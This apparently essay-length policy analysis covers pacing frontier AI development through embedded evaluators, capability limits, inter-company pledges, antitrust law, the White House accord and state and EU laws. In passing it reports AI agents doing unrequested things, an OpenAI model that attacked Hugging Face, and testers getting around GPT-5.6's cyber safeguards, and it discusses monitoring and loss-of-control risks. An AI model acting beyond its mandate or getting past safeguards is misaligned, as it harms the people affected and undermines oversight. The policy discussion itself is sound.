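According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise (including an understanding of how a model might fool a test), financial independence from the company, access that extends to training, and freedom to publish. METR's team works separately even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This separation should reassure a developer that fears leaks because its evaluator may also assess competitors.

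The companies offered these terms reluctantly. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. To judge a risk, an evaluator often needs facts that a company regards as trade secrets, such as its training methods. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR publicly asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about what evaluators couldn't see. Mowshowitz thinks neither company has yet delivered the employee-like access it promised, because protecting intellectual property makes full access expensive and annoying.

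Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure, while "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He says they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. A developer also chooses its evaluators and is bound only by its own promise to keep them, while a bank can neither choose nor dismiss its examiners. Anthropic could end METR's access, though it would then have to explain why.

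Six people may still be enough to check one simple promise. It is much easier to establish whether a company used a certain model for a certain purpose during a given fortnight than whether the company is safe.

### A common limit on capability

On 22 November Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to pass a certain level of capability until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behavior. He would judge capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word).

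The logarithm of perplexity is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower value means better predictions. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, and GPT-4 40%. OpenAI saw major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity once its models fell below 0.8. Pachocki expects more between 0.68 and 0.70, where the typical probability reaches about 50%, but he doesn't know what they will be.

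Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) makes clear that this range is not Pachocki's proposed limit. He named no limit or starting date, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. OpenAI hasn't settled who would enforce a limit.

Companies divide text into tokens differently, as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Suppose one company's model splits a passage into 130 tokens and averages a log-perplexity of 0.80 per token, for a total of 104. A second company's model predicts the passage equally well but splits it into 160 tokens, so its average is 104/160, or 0.65. The second model would appear to have passed a limit of 0.70, while the first would still be well short of it. Developers could avoid this by dividing the total by the number of characters and testing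 every model on the same text. They would also have to keep that text out of everyone's training data. OpenAI measured its models on its internal code, which no competitor can use.

Perplexity also misses abilities that a model gains after pretraining, such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore stop at the limit and keep making its model more capable in other ways. Still, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing than computing power, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. OpenAI has also backed the proposal with action by publishing its figures, which gave competitors useful information about its progress.

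### A pledge among three developers

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, Anthropic argued in June that a joint pause would need agreement among several well-resourced developers, conditions for starting and lifting it, and someone to oversee it. A smaller pledge would need the same three things.

Suppose developers A, B and C each use their newest model to help build the next one. They consider a longer version of Anthropic's wait, in which a developer may use a new frontier model for safety research but not capability research during the 60 days after training it.

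If each company promises to wait once it has evidence that the others are waiting, none of them will start waiting. OpenAI described this predicament in November, when it said it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)). The three companies could solve this by each leaving a signed pledge with an independent organisation. The pledges take effect only once all three have arrived, so a company risks nothing by signing first. Evaluators then confirm that they can see every model in training at each company, and the rule applies to the next model that each one finishes. The rule expires after a year unless all three renew it.

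If C refuses to sign, the pledge doesn't start, which gives C a veto. A and B could remove the veto by agreeing to wait 14 days if only two developers sign and 60 if all three do. C could then get both rivals to wait another 46 days by signing. But it also benefits from staying out, because its rivals wait 14 days and it doesn't wait. It will sign only if it prefers a long wait for everyone to a short one for its rivals alone. If C considers the danger small, A and B can't do much to persuade it. In Gan's model of the race, restraint by only some developers achieves much less than a common rule.

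Suppose C signs the agreement, then secretly uses its new model to help develop the next one from the first day. C's evaluators could look for this in the records of which model ran which job, and could check who wrote new code. At Anthropic, Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company adopts, so a month of capability research with no model named as an author would look suspicious. Engineers might also mention the violation in private interviews.

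C could hide the breach by keeping a minor stage of training running and claiming that the 60 days hadn't begun. It could also describe the work as safety research, or train a smaller model on the new one's outputs and use that instead. The pledge should therefore state that the 60 days begin when anyone first uses the model, let the evaluators decide what counts as safety research, and cover any model derived from the new one.

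How often the evaluators check also matters. Say they check once, after 30 days, with a 50% chance of finding the breach. C gains 30 days of forbidden research if they find it and 60 if they don't, or 45 on average. If a penalty worth P days applies when C is caught, cheating doesn't pay as long as

0.5 × (30 − P) + 0.5 × 60 < 0, which simplifies to P > 90.

If they instead check every ten days, with the same chance of finding the breach each time, C's average gain falls to about 20 days, and a penalty worth slightly more than that is enough. This assumes that the checks are independent. If C hides the breach somewhere the evaluators never look, more frequent checks won't help.

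It is hard to impose any such penalty through a voluntary pledge. If C breaks the pledge, A and B can stop waiting, but C keeps what it has already gained. The threat of ending the pledge deters C only if C values having its rivals wait in future. Otherwise, each company would have to hand over something beforehand, such as a large deposit that it forfeits if an agreed arbitrator finds a breach. It is unclear whether competition law allows rivals to make such an agreement.

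The pledge also has to hold when a company breaks it by accident. A coding tool might switch to the newest model automatically, and the agents at OpenAI did many things in 2026 that nobody had asked them to do. If any breach released everyone from the pledge, one engineer's mistake could restart the race. Giving the company a week to report and correct a first breach would prevent this, although a company that broke the pledge deliberately could also use that week.

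### How companies have kept earlier pledges

In July 2023 seven American companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and openness, and others joined later. Jennifer Wang and colleagues graded 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The average score was about half the available points, though OpenAI got more than 80%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%. The grades depend on what companies had disclosed, so a low one may reflect secrecy rather than poor security. Even then, the commitment failed in one respect, because outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had kept it.

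At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the following February. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set. By the end of 2025, METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks, none of them Chinese, although the Chinese developer Zhipu had signed. xAI had only a draft ready by the deadline and finished it six months late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a safety report on it, and 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its promise. Google said it had kept its commitments.

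The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has been more useful for sharing information. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In 2025 the members agreed to tell each other about weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier AI. They do so in confidence, so the public can't judge how well the agreement works. The forum doesn't limit how quickly its members may advance.

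Companies have been better at keeping promises to publish something than promises that could block a release. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, partly defends vague early commitments by comparing them to a rough first version of a product, which a company tries out and improves. He suggests that critics should ask how often companies revise their commitments and whether they resolve the open questions. This is reasonable for a new field, but a company that can revise a pledge can also weaken it, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Three companies that had signed a conditional pledge would need to know that no signatory could change it alone.

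### Who gains from a slower race?

Amodei published his September essay while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and the company raised $81.3 billion on 19 November, eleven days before Part 2 appeared. A company that warns that AI may soon be dangerously powerful is also telling investors that it will soon be very powerful. A Chinese analysis from Fudan University places Anthropic's call for a conditional pause in a broader strategy that includes defence work, cybersecurity and policy advocacy. Amodei answers that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. The training delay supports him somewhat, since a company that cared only about its share price would probably not have announced one so soon after its listing. But motives are hard to prove, and the terms of an agreement are better evidence, because a sincere company would accept a limit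 that still applied when it was behind.

Another complaint is that the leaders would write rules that keep others out. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, argues that rules suited to companies with large legal teams let the incumbents "close the club behind them" (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)). Amodei would apply his rules only to developers at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt. This answers the complaint well for a company that makes videos, but poorly for one that hopes to catch up with Anthropic, because that company would face the full burden of the rules just as it became a serious competitor. Audits and paperwork favour large companies, whereas a limit on capability stops the leaders first and gives everyone else time to catch up.

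The lack of penalties is harder to answer. Mowshowitz doubts that audits would have any force, and thinks a company could meet the requirements with a risk report that reveals little. Amodei largely agrees that voluntary measures aren't enough. UA.News quotes him as saying that "the only way to ensure widespread compliance is to enshrine it in law". He defends voluntary steps as something companies can do while they wait for legislation. These steps also give legislators an already tried practice to work from. METR's dispute over redactions, for example, has shown what a law on evaluators would need to settle.

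Developers outside the group could undo whatever its members achieved. While OpenAI and Anthropic were delaying models, Google, which had not promised to wait, released four versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Chinese developers are a larger problem for any pledge among American companies. Amodei puts them six to twelve months behind, so a pledge that delayed its members by three months would use up a quarter to a half of their lead. That leaves room for a 60-day wait, but a pledge that lasted for several generations of models would need either a way to slow the Chinese developers or their agreement to join.

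## Does antitrust law allow rivals to agree to slow down?

If three developers pledged to wait 60 days before using new models for capability research, they would be competitors agreeing to hold back their products, however good their reasons. Antitrust law exists to prevent such agreements. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the central US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and its listed examples include agreements to limit or control "technical development".

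Both laws leave a company free to slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic announced their 2026 delays separately, so those delays raise little difficulty. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* points out that embedded evaluators also raise little difficulty, because a developer can let them in without consulting a rival. But three companies couldn't escape the law by each leaving a signed pledge with an independent organisation, because US courts can find an agreement when competitors separately accept a plan that each knows the others are considering.

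Companies that misjudge what antitrust law allows can owe large sums. Customers who win a US antitrust case receive three times their losses, so companies whose joint delay cost buyers $2 billion would owe $6 billion. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking EU competition law.

### Two ways to judge an agreement

US courts condemn some agreements without asking what effect they had. These include price fixing, dividing up customers, and "naked" limits on output, which serve no purpose except to reduce competition. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, which means weighing an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits to competition. They usually apply the same rule to ancillary restraints, which are restrictions that a legitimate joint project reasonably needs.

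EU law similarly separates agreements whose object is to restrict competition from those that have that effect. Either kind can in principle qualify for an exemption if it brings progress whose benefits consumers share, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves enough competition in the market.

How a court classifies a pacing agreement could decide the case. Holland & Knight think a US court would be unlikely to accept any safety justification for an agreement it considered a naked restriction. They contrast a promise to "collectively slow capability development" with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable.

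Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* draws a similar line between sharing technical warnings and coordinating the pace of development. General antitrust rules suggest roughly this order, from safest to riskiest:

| Agreement | Likely treatment in the United States | What would add to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident reports | Usually lawful | Details of costs, customers or product plans |
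| Common testing standards | Judged by their effects | A test designed to keep a competitor out |
| A joint release date | Uncertain, and possibly condemned outright | A date unconnected to any joint safety work |
| A cap on training speed | The likeliest to be condemned outright | No stated danger and no end date |

Sharing incident reports has the clearest official support. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said that companies could generally exchange technical information about cyber threats. According to Mondaq, the statement covered information such as threat signatures and defensive measures, not prices, output or strategic plans.

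Testing standards are common in other industries, but companies have abused them. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a maker of steel electrical conduit. The company and other steel producers had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members, who voted down a standard that would have approved plastic conduit.

A joint release date could be lawful or unlawful. If three developers found that their models shared a flaw, they might agree to hold the models back until a joint team had fixed it. That delay would be tied to a specific danger and end once the flaw was fixed. If they agreed only that nobody would release a model before June, they would look much more like a cartel. A cap on training speed is riskier still, because it limits the main thing frontier developers compete on. The 60-day wait would probably be easier to defend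 if the companies used the time to test each new model together.

### Can companies argue that competition is dangerous?

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, holding that companies can't defend a restriction by claiming that "competition itself is unreasonable", and that exceptions for potentially dangerous goods would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

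This is a serious obstacle because the usual argument for pacing is that competition makes developers careless. A judge could accept the race models of Gan or of Armstrong and colleagues and still rule that only Congress may act on them. One antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argues that the decision may bar courts from weighing safety against competition at all.

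According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output and helps competition, and that the doctrine of ancillary restraints protects agreements that do so. On this view, buyers get more AI in the long run if a disaster doesn't wreck the market. A court is allowed to consider that benefit, but the companies would have to prove it with evidence about a disaster that hasn't happened.

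John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have weakened their legal position by talking about slowing down. They could have stressed the joint development of safety protocols and presented delayed releases as a side effect. This would help only if the protocols really needed the extra time, since a court wouldn't simply accept the companies' description.

Another danger is that rivals will use cooperation to hold back improvements, as car makers were accused of doing in two cases. In 1969 the Justice Department accused four American car makers and their trade association of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, partly by agreeing on when to install it. They settled that year without admitting wrongdoing, so no court ruled on whether they had broken the law. Much later, the European Commission fined car makers that had worked together on emissions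 technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. Clubic puts the fines at about $1 billion.

Those companies held back technology that protected the public, while AI developers would be holding back technology they consider dangerous. The cases are therefore a weak argument against a careful pause, but they do point to a risk in common testing standards. If developers agreed to run the same ten safety tests and no others, they would be limiting competition on safety. They could avoid this by agreeing on a minimum set of tests and letting any member run more.

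EU law also has a more encouraging precedent. In a decision published in 2000, the European Commission allowed washing-machine makers to agree to stop making and importing their least efficient models. It counted the environmental benefit to society as well as the savings on buyers' electricity bills. AI developers could make a similar argument about avoiding harm to the public. But nobody can calculate the benefit of a 60-day wait nearly as confidently as the Commission could calculate how much electricity the new machines would save.

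### Ways to get permission

In his September essay, Amodei suggested that coordination might need "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". There are several ways to provide these, some more protective than others.

| Route | What it protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Conduct that fits a published description, while the agencies keep to it | Private and state lawsuits |
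| Review letter | One specific plan, while the Justice Department keeps its view | Private and state lawsuits |
| Standards body | Mainly the body itself | Lawsuits against its members |
| Registered research venture | Joint research, from outright condemnation and triple damages | Limits on members' separate research |
| Agreement supervised by government | Actions that officials have approved | Anything beyond the approved plan |
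| Statutory exemption | Whatever Congress lists | Foreign law, and disputes over the conditions |

Of the options, guidance is the quickest to issue and the easiest to withdraw. The two antitrust agencies published general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000, then withdrew them in the last weeks of the Biden administration without a replacement. CEI, a free-market research group, complained about this when it asked for guidance on AI safety. According to ProMarket, the agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026, and the inquiry mentioned emerging technologies. *The “Safety” Cartel*, published in the newsletter aicentral, reported in July that the comment period had closed in May and that no new guidelines had appeared.

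Mondaq adds that an agency can explain how it reads the law but can't create an exemption. Judges may find its guidance persuasive, but a customer or a smaller rival could still sue.

Companies can seek a review letter by describing a plan to the Justice Department, which then states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. This would suit a pledge with precise terms, such as the 60-day wait. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also gives standards bodies and joint research ventures some protection, but it generally doesn't cover agreements that restrict members' independent research, as a pacing agreement would.

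The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, offers a precedent for closer government supervision. One section lets officials sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives the participants a defence against antitrust suits. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. The attorney general must first find that no less restrictive arrangement would achieve the purpose. The agreement must also serve national defence, so an administration that believes national defence requires rapid AI development is unlikely to sponsor a slowdown.

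Companies are also free to lobby together for a law that slows all of them. The Supreme Court ruled in 1961 that antitrust law allows joint lobbying, even when the companies' aim is to hurt a competitor. A limit set by law avoids most antitrust problems because it isn't an agreement between companies.

### Protection or pretext?

Officials from both parties say existing law allows companies to work together on safety. Mondaq quotes Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, as saying that legitimate safety work needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don’t prohibit that kind of work". Lina Khan, Biden's FTC chair, also thinks existing law is sufficient. Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division under President Trump, said in September that the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 cybersecurity guidance to cover AI.

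OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that month that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and didn't need a waiver to do so. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports Bloomberg's impression that the talks were about safety cooperation rather than an agreement to slow down. Amodei had asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Whether a waiver is needed depends partly on what the companies discuss. Lehane is probably right that they can share incident reports without one, but Amodei has good reason to want one before anyone discusses a limit on training.

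Supporters of clearer protection worry that antitrust law may stop companies from cooperating at all. Lawfare argues that the possibility of an investigation can deter cautious companies, and the International Center for Law & Economics cites the suggestion that antitrust concerns kept unreleased models out of OpenAI and Anthropic's joint tests in 2025. Commercial secrecy could also explain this, so the example is weak evidence of the law's effect.

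Woodward said on 17 September that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting, but that none had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. The lack of requests is hard to reconcile with the idea that legal uncertainty held the companies back. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators, seeking a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. A developer that says it would slow down if the law allowed it could also send the Justice Department a draft agreement and ask for a review letter. That would take little effort and would show exactly what the developer was willing to sign.

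Other critics think the request is a trick. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* notes that he was giving his personal opinion. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the request a pretext for building a cartel, and Hanley and Rao (2026) call it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

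The companies could profit from a slower race even if the danger were imaginary. An ordinary cartel sells less so that it can charge more. Developers that agreed to train new models less often would save on computing power, and each existing model would stay competitive for longer. These incentives are a reason to insist that outsiders can read the terms and that the limit ends when the stated danger does. They don't prove bad faith, since the same agreement could also make everyone safer.

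Most of the experts whose answers the Chamber of Commerce published in November opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance, and several suggested review letters. One warned that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. The Chamber is a business lobby and published the answers without names, so the survey is only a rough guide to expert opinion.

### The exemption before Congress

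Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, had introduced an antitrust exemption in July, before Amodei's essay. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Schiff's office, presents the exemption mainly as a defence against foreign companies that copy American models. Google and safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute endorsed it.

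The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies share information about serious AI security risks. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the "development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI, as well as its release, to reduce those risks. These risks include weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of another listed harm.

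To use the exemption for the 60-day wait, the three developers would first send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the restriction, but they wouldn't need its approval. If someone sued, the developers would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that any part of the agreement serving another purpose was insubstantial. They could therefore lose the defence because of an executive's email about saving money on training.

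The attorney general could also ask a court to stop an agreement that was reasonably likely to increase AI security risks overall. Those risks include AI development by hostile states that poses a threat, so an attorney general who thought a pause would help China could try to block it.

Two features of the bill give the cartel objection some force. The bill says that the exemption for sharing information doesn't permit price fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts, but it doesn't say the same about agreements to delay. Companies that used a delay to fix prices would still fail the test of purpose, but an explicit ban would be safer. The bill also keeps the notices secret, so customers and smaller competitors might never learn what the leading developers had agreed. Congress could let companies withhold technical details but require them to publish the length of any delay and the conditions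 for ending it.

Even if Congress passed the bill, it would protect companies only from US law. Frontier developers sell in Europe, so they would also need to comply with Article 101.

The bill's prospects were unclear in early December. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, but the final version might not include it. The Senate failed to open debate on the defence bill in July, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, described the defence bill as still pending on 1 December. If Congress doesn't pass the exemption before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to start again in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses.

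The cyber threat-sharing law that the sponsors used as their model also needs renewing. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the law expires on 11 December and that the House's version of the defence bill would extend it to 2035.

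## How can a government tie capability progress to safety?

A law can change the payoffs that make each developer prefer speed. In the original prisoner's dilemma, racing scored 1 point more than being careful if the rival was careful, and 2 points more if the rival raced. A government fine for racing worth more than 1 point makes care the better choice when the rival is careful, and one worth more than 2 points makes it the better choice whatever the rival does. With the larger fine, a developer no longer has to trust its rivals, and because they face the same fine, it is unlikely to be the only careful one. If the government catches only half of the developers that race, the fines have to be twice as large.

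### Four things a rule can limit

| Rule on | Example | What a developer may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish a report on each new model | Release a dangerous model after describing it |
| Safeguards | Protect model weights from theft | Advance as fast as it likes behind the safeguards |
| Release | Pass an outside test before selling a model | Use an unreleased model to build the next one |
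| Speed | Wait before using a new model for capability research | Sell existing models and do safety research |

Only a rule on speed limits the race directly. The other rules slow it when complying takes time, which may be a few days or many months. Release rules also have a serious gap because they don't cover models that a developer never means to release, such as the OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face.

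### The White House accord

The US government has relied on a promise. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella and AMD's Lisa Su among those who attended the meeting without signing. The accord is one page long. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of it, including the four layers of control that each company promises to set up:

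1. Controls that monitor models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

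The accord has no legal force and sets no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common auditor or testing method. The accord also does not require companies to publish what their auditors find. Two companies could therefore pass very different audits, and outsiders could not compare them.

At a meeting on 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force set several deadlines (CNA, 2026). By 31 December, the companies are to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce how they will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, they are to adopt minimum internal standards, and their board committees "will aim" to have met to review compliance. The companies will therefore hire auditors up to a month before there are agreed standards to audit against, which may do no harm if the auditors help to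 write the standards.

Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race, because each developer still decides how much computing power to put into capability research and still gains as much as before from a head start. This would remain true even if Congress turned all four layers into law, as the accord's text suggests it might one day.

A defender of the accord could answer with Gan's own figures. If audits led every developer to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety research, the chance of catastrophe would fall about three quarters as much as it would under a common rule that added a year of delay, even though developers would race harder. The signatories have also promised to make repairs, which take time, as OpenAI's September pause showed. More modestly, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, says in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by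 Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) that audits should give people more confidence that the technology will work as intended.

This reply is fair but limited, because the accord doesn't ask for any particular amount of safety research or say that training must stop during repairs. A company that feared losing its lead could fix a problem slowly while training its next model.

The administration doesn't want to go further. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms to the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring developers to report their safety tests to the government. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), he brought back a voluntary version on 2 June 2026, under which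 the government can review frontier models before release.

Yet the same administration has held back individual models. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* describes how OpenAI, at the government's request, first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners and released it to the public about two weeks later. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their hacking abilities. Testing before release was useful for GPT-5.6, since Britain's AI Security Institute got around the model's cyber safeguards within hours and OpenAI says it fixed the weakness before the launch. But case-by-case requests give developers little idea of what will satisfy the government and leave a lot of room for favouritism.

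### Laws that already bind developers

The European Union and several American states have gone further than the accord by attaching penalties to their rules.

| Law | What a developer must do | In force | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
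| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and report serious incidents | Since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and follow it, and report serious incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before training or selling a model. The EU law comes closest, since it lets the European Commission order a company to restrict or withdraw a model already on sale. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it. New York dropped a similar ban from the RAISE Act before it became final.

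The American fines are tiny compared with the rewards of racing. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. If breaking the rules gained it a lead worth $1 billion, a $1 million fine wouldn't deter it even if it were certain to be caught. The maximum European fine for the same company is $1.5 billion, which would deter it if the chance of paying the full amount were above two thirds. Bad publicity and nervous customers would add some deterrence in both cases.

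California's law may already have a test case. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, has argued that SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) may have broken it by releasing Grok 4.5 without the required report.

SB 53 also encourages companies to publish frameworks that are easy to follow, because it penalizes them for breaking the frameworks they publish. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and he takes this as proof that a developer will write one document for the law and another "for real". Anthropic may have wanted separate texts to suit its lawyers and its safety researchers. Still, if the two documents differ, the state can enforce only the compliance framework.

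Illinois's SB 315 adds an audit requirement. This should make it harder for a developer to ignore its own framework, because an outsider checks what it did. But the auditor checks only whether the developer kept its promises, so a developer with a weak framework can still pass. To make developers safer than they have chosen to be, the law has to set the standard itself.

### Power to stop a release

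In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes making the release of powerful AI models depend on safety tests. He backed the laws in California, New York and Illinois when the dangers were still vague, because he feared that stricter rules would create paperwork and miss the real risks. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough for a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Outside testers would examine every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the results were bad enough, the government could block or reverse the model's release.

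In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Dean Ball doubts that any licensing body could manage this. Ball helped to write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, but he too thinks leaving the industry alone is unlikely to work. He argues that the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for a single agency, which would also come under pressure from both the industry and its opponents. He would have private organisations verify developers' safety claims. Amodei's limit of four dangers addresses the variety of risks reasonably well, but not the pressure on the agency.

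Amodei would accept private testers too, provided the government authorised and inspected them. Their independence would then depend largely on who picks and pays them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities and could switch to another agency. The agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. Under the White House accord, each company likewise hires its own auditor. A regulator could avoid this conflict of interest by charging every developer a fee and assigning the testers itself.

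The FAA's experience with the 737 MAX shows the danger of letting companies certify their own products. The agency let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work because they knew the aircraft better than its inspectors did. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people, before the agency grounded the rest. AI developers have an even larger knowledge advantage over any government, so governments will be more tempted to let them certify their own systems.

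### A speed limit on automated research

Blocking a release doesn't stop a developer from using the model internally. Amodei tries to close this gap in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which sets out five principles for a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises them:

- Developers assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
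- Independent testers examine models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
- Embedded evaluators get employee-like access.
- Developers wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to build its successor.
- Developers meet mandatory safety thresholds before they advance any further.

The waiting period limits how fast capabilities advance. Freedom Bunker reports that a qualified agency could extend it, and that Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The comparison is apt because the wait slows acceleration more than it slows ordinary progress. Researchers can still use the previous model during the wait, so the developer loses only the new model's improvements over the old one.

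Suppose the old model doubles the speed of research. That is roughly what METR found at Anthropic in November, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If the new model would triple the speed, then over a 60-day wait the developer works at two thirds of the pace it could have managed, and loses 20 days. If the new model would make research ten times as fast, it works at a fifth of the possible pace and loses 48 days. In general, as long as the next model takes longer to build than the wait lasts,

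days lost = length of wait × (1 − old speed ÷ new speed).

So the rule slows development only a little while AI improves steadily, but a lot when a new model is far better at research than the last, which is when people most need time to study it. It doesn't rule out runaway progress, though. If the old model could already finish a successor within 60 days, development would continue during the wait, always using models that were two months out of date.

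*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, instead recommends defining in advance the point at which automated research becomes dangerous. If a company passed that point, the government would give it incentives to move resources out of the riskiest research and into safety or into spreading the benefits of existing AI. The paper was written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank that is unsure whether slowing down would do more good than harm. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further and ban superintelligent AI permanently. Under their bill, a regulator would not have to manage the pace of the final steps to superintelligence, but someone would still have to decide which model is one step short of it.

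### A cap on risk

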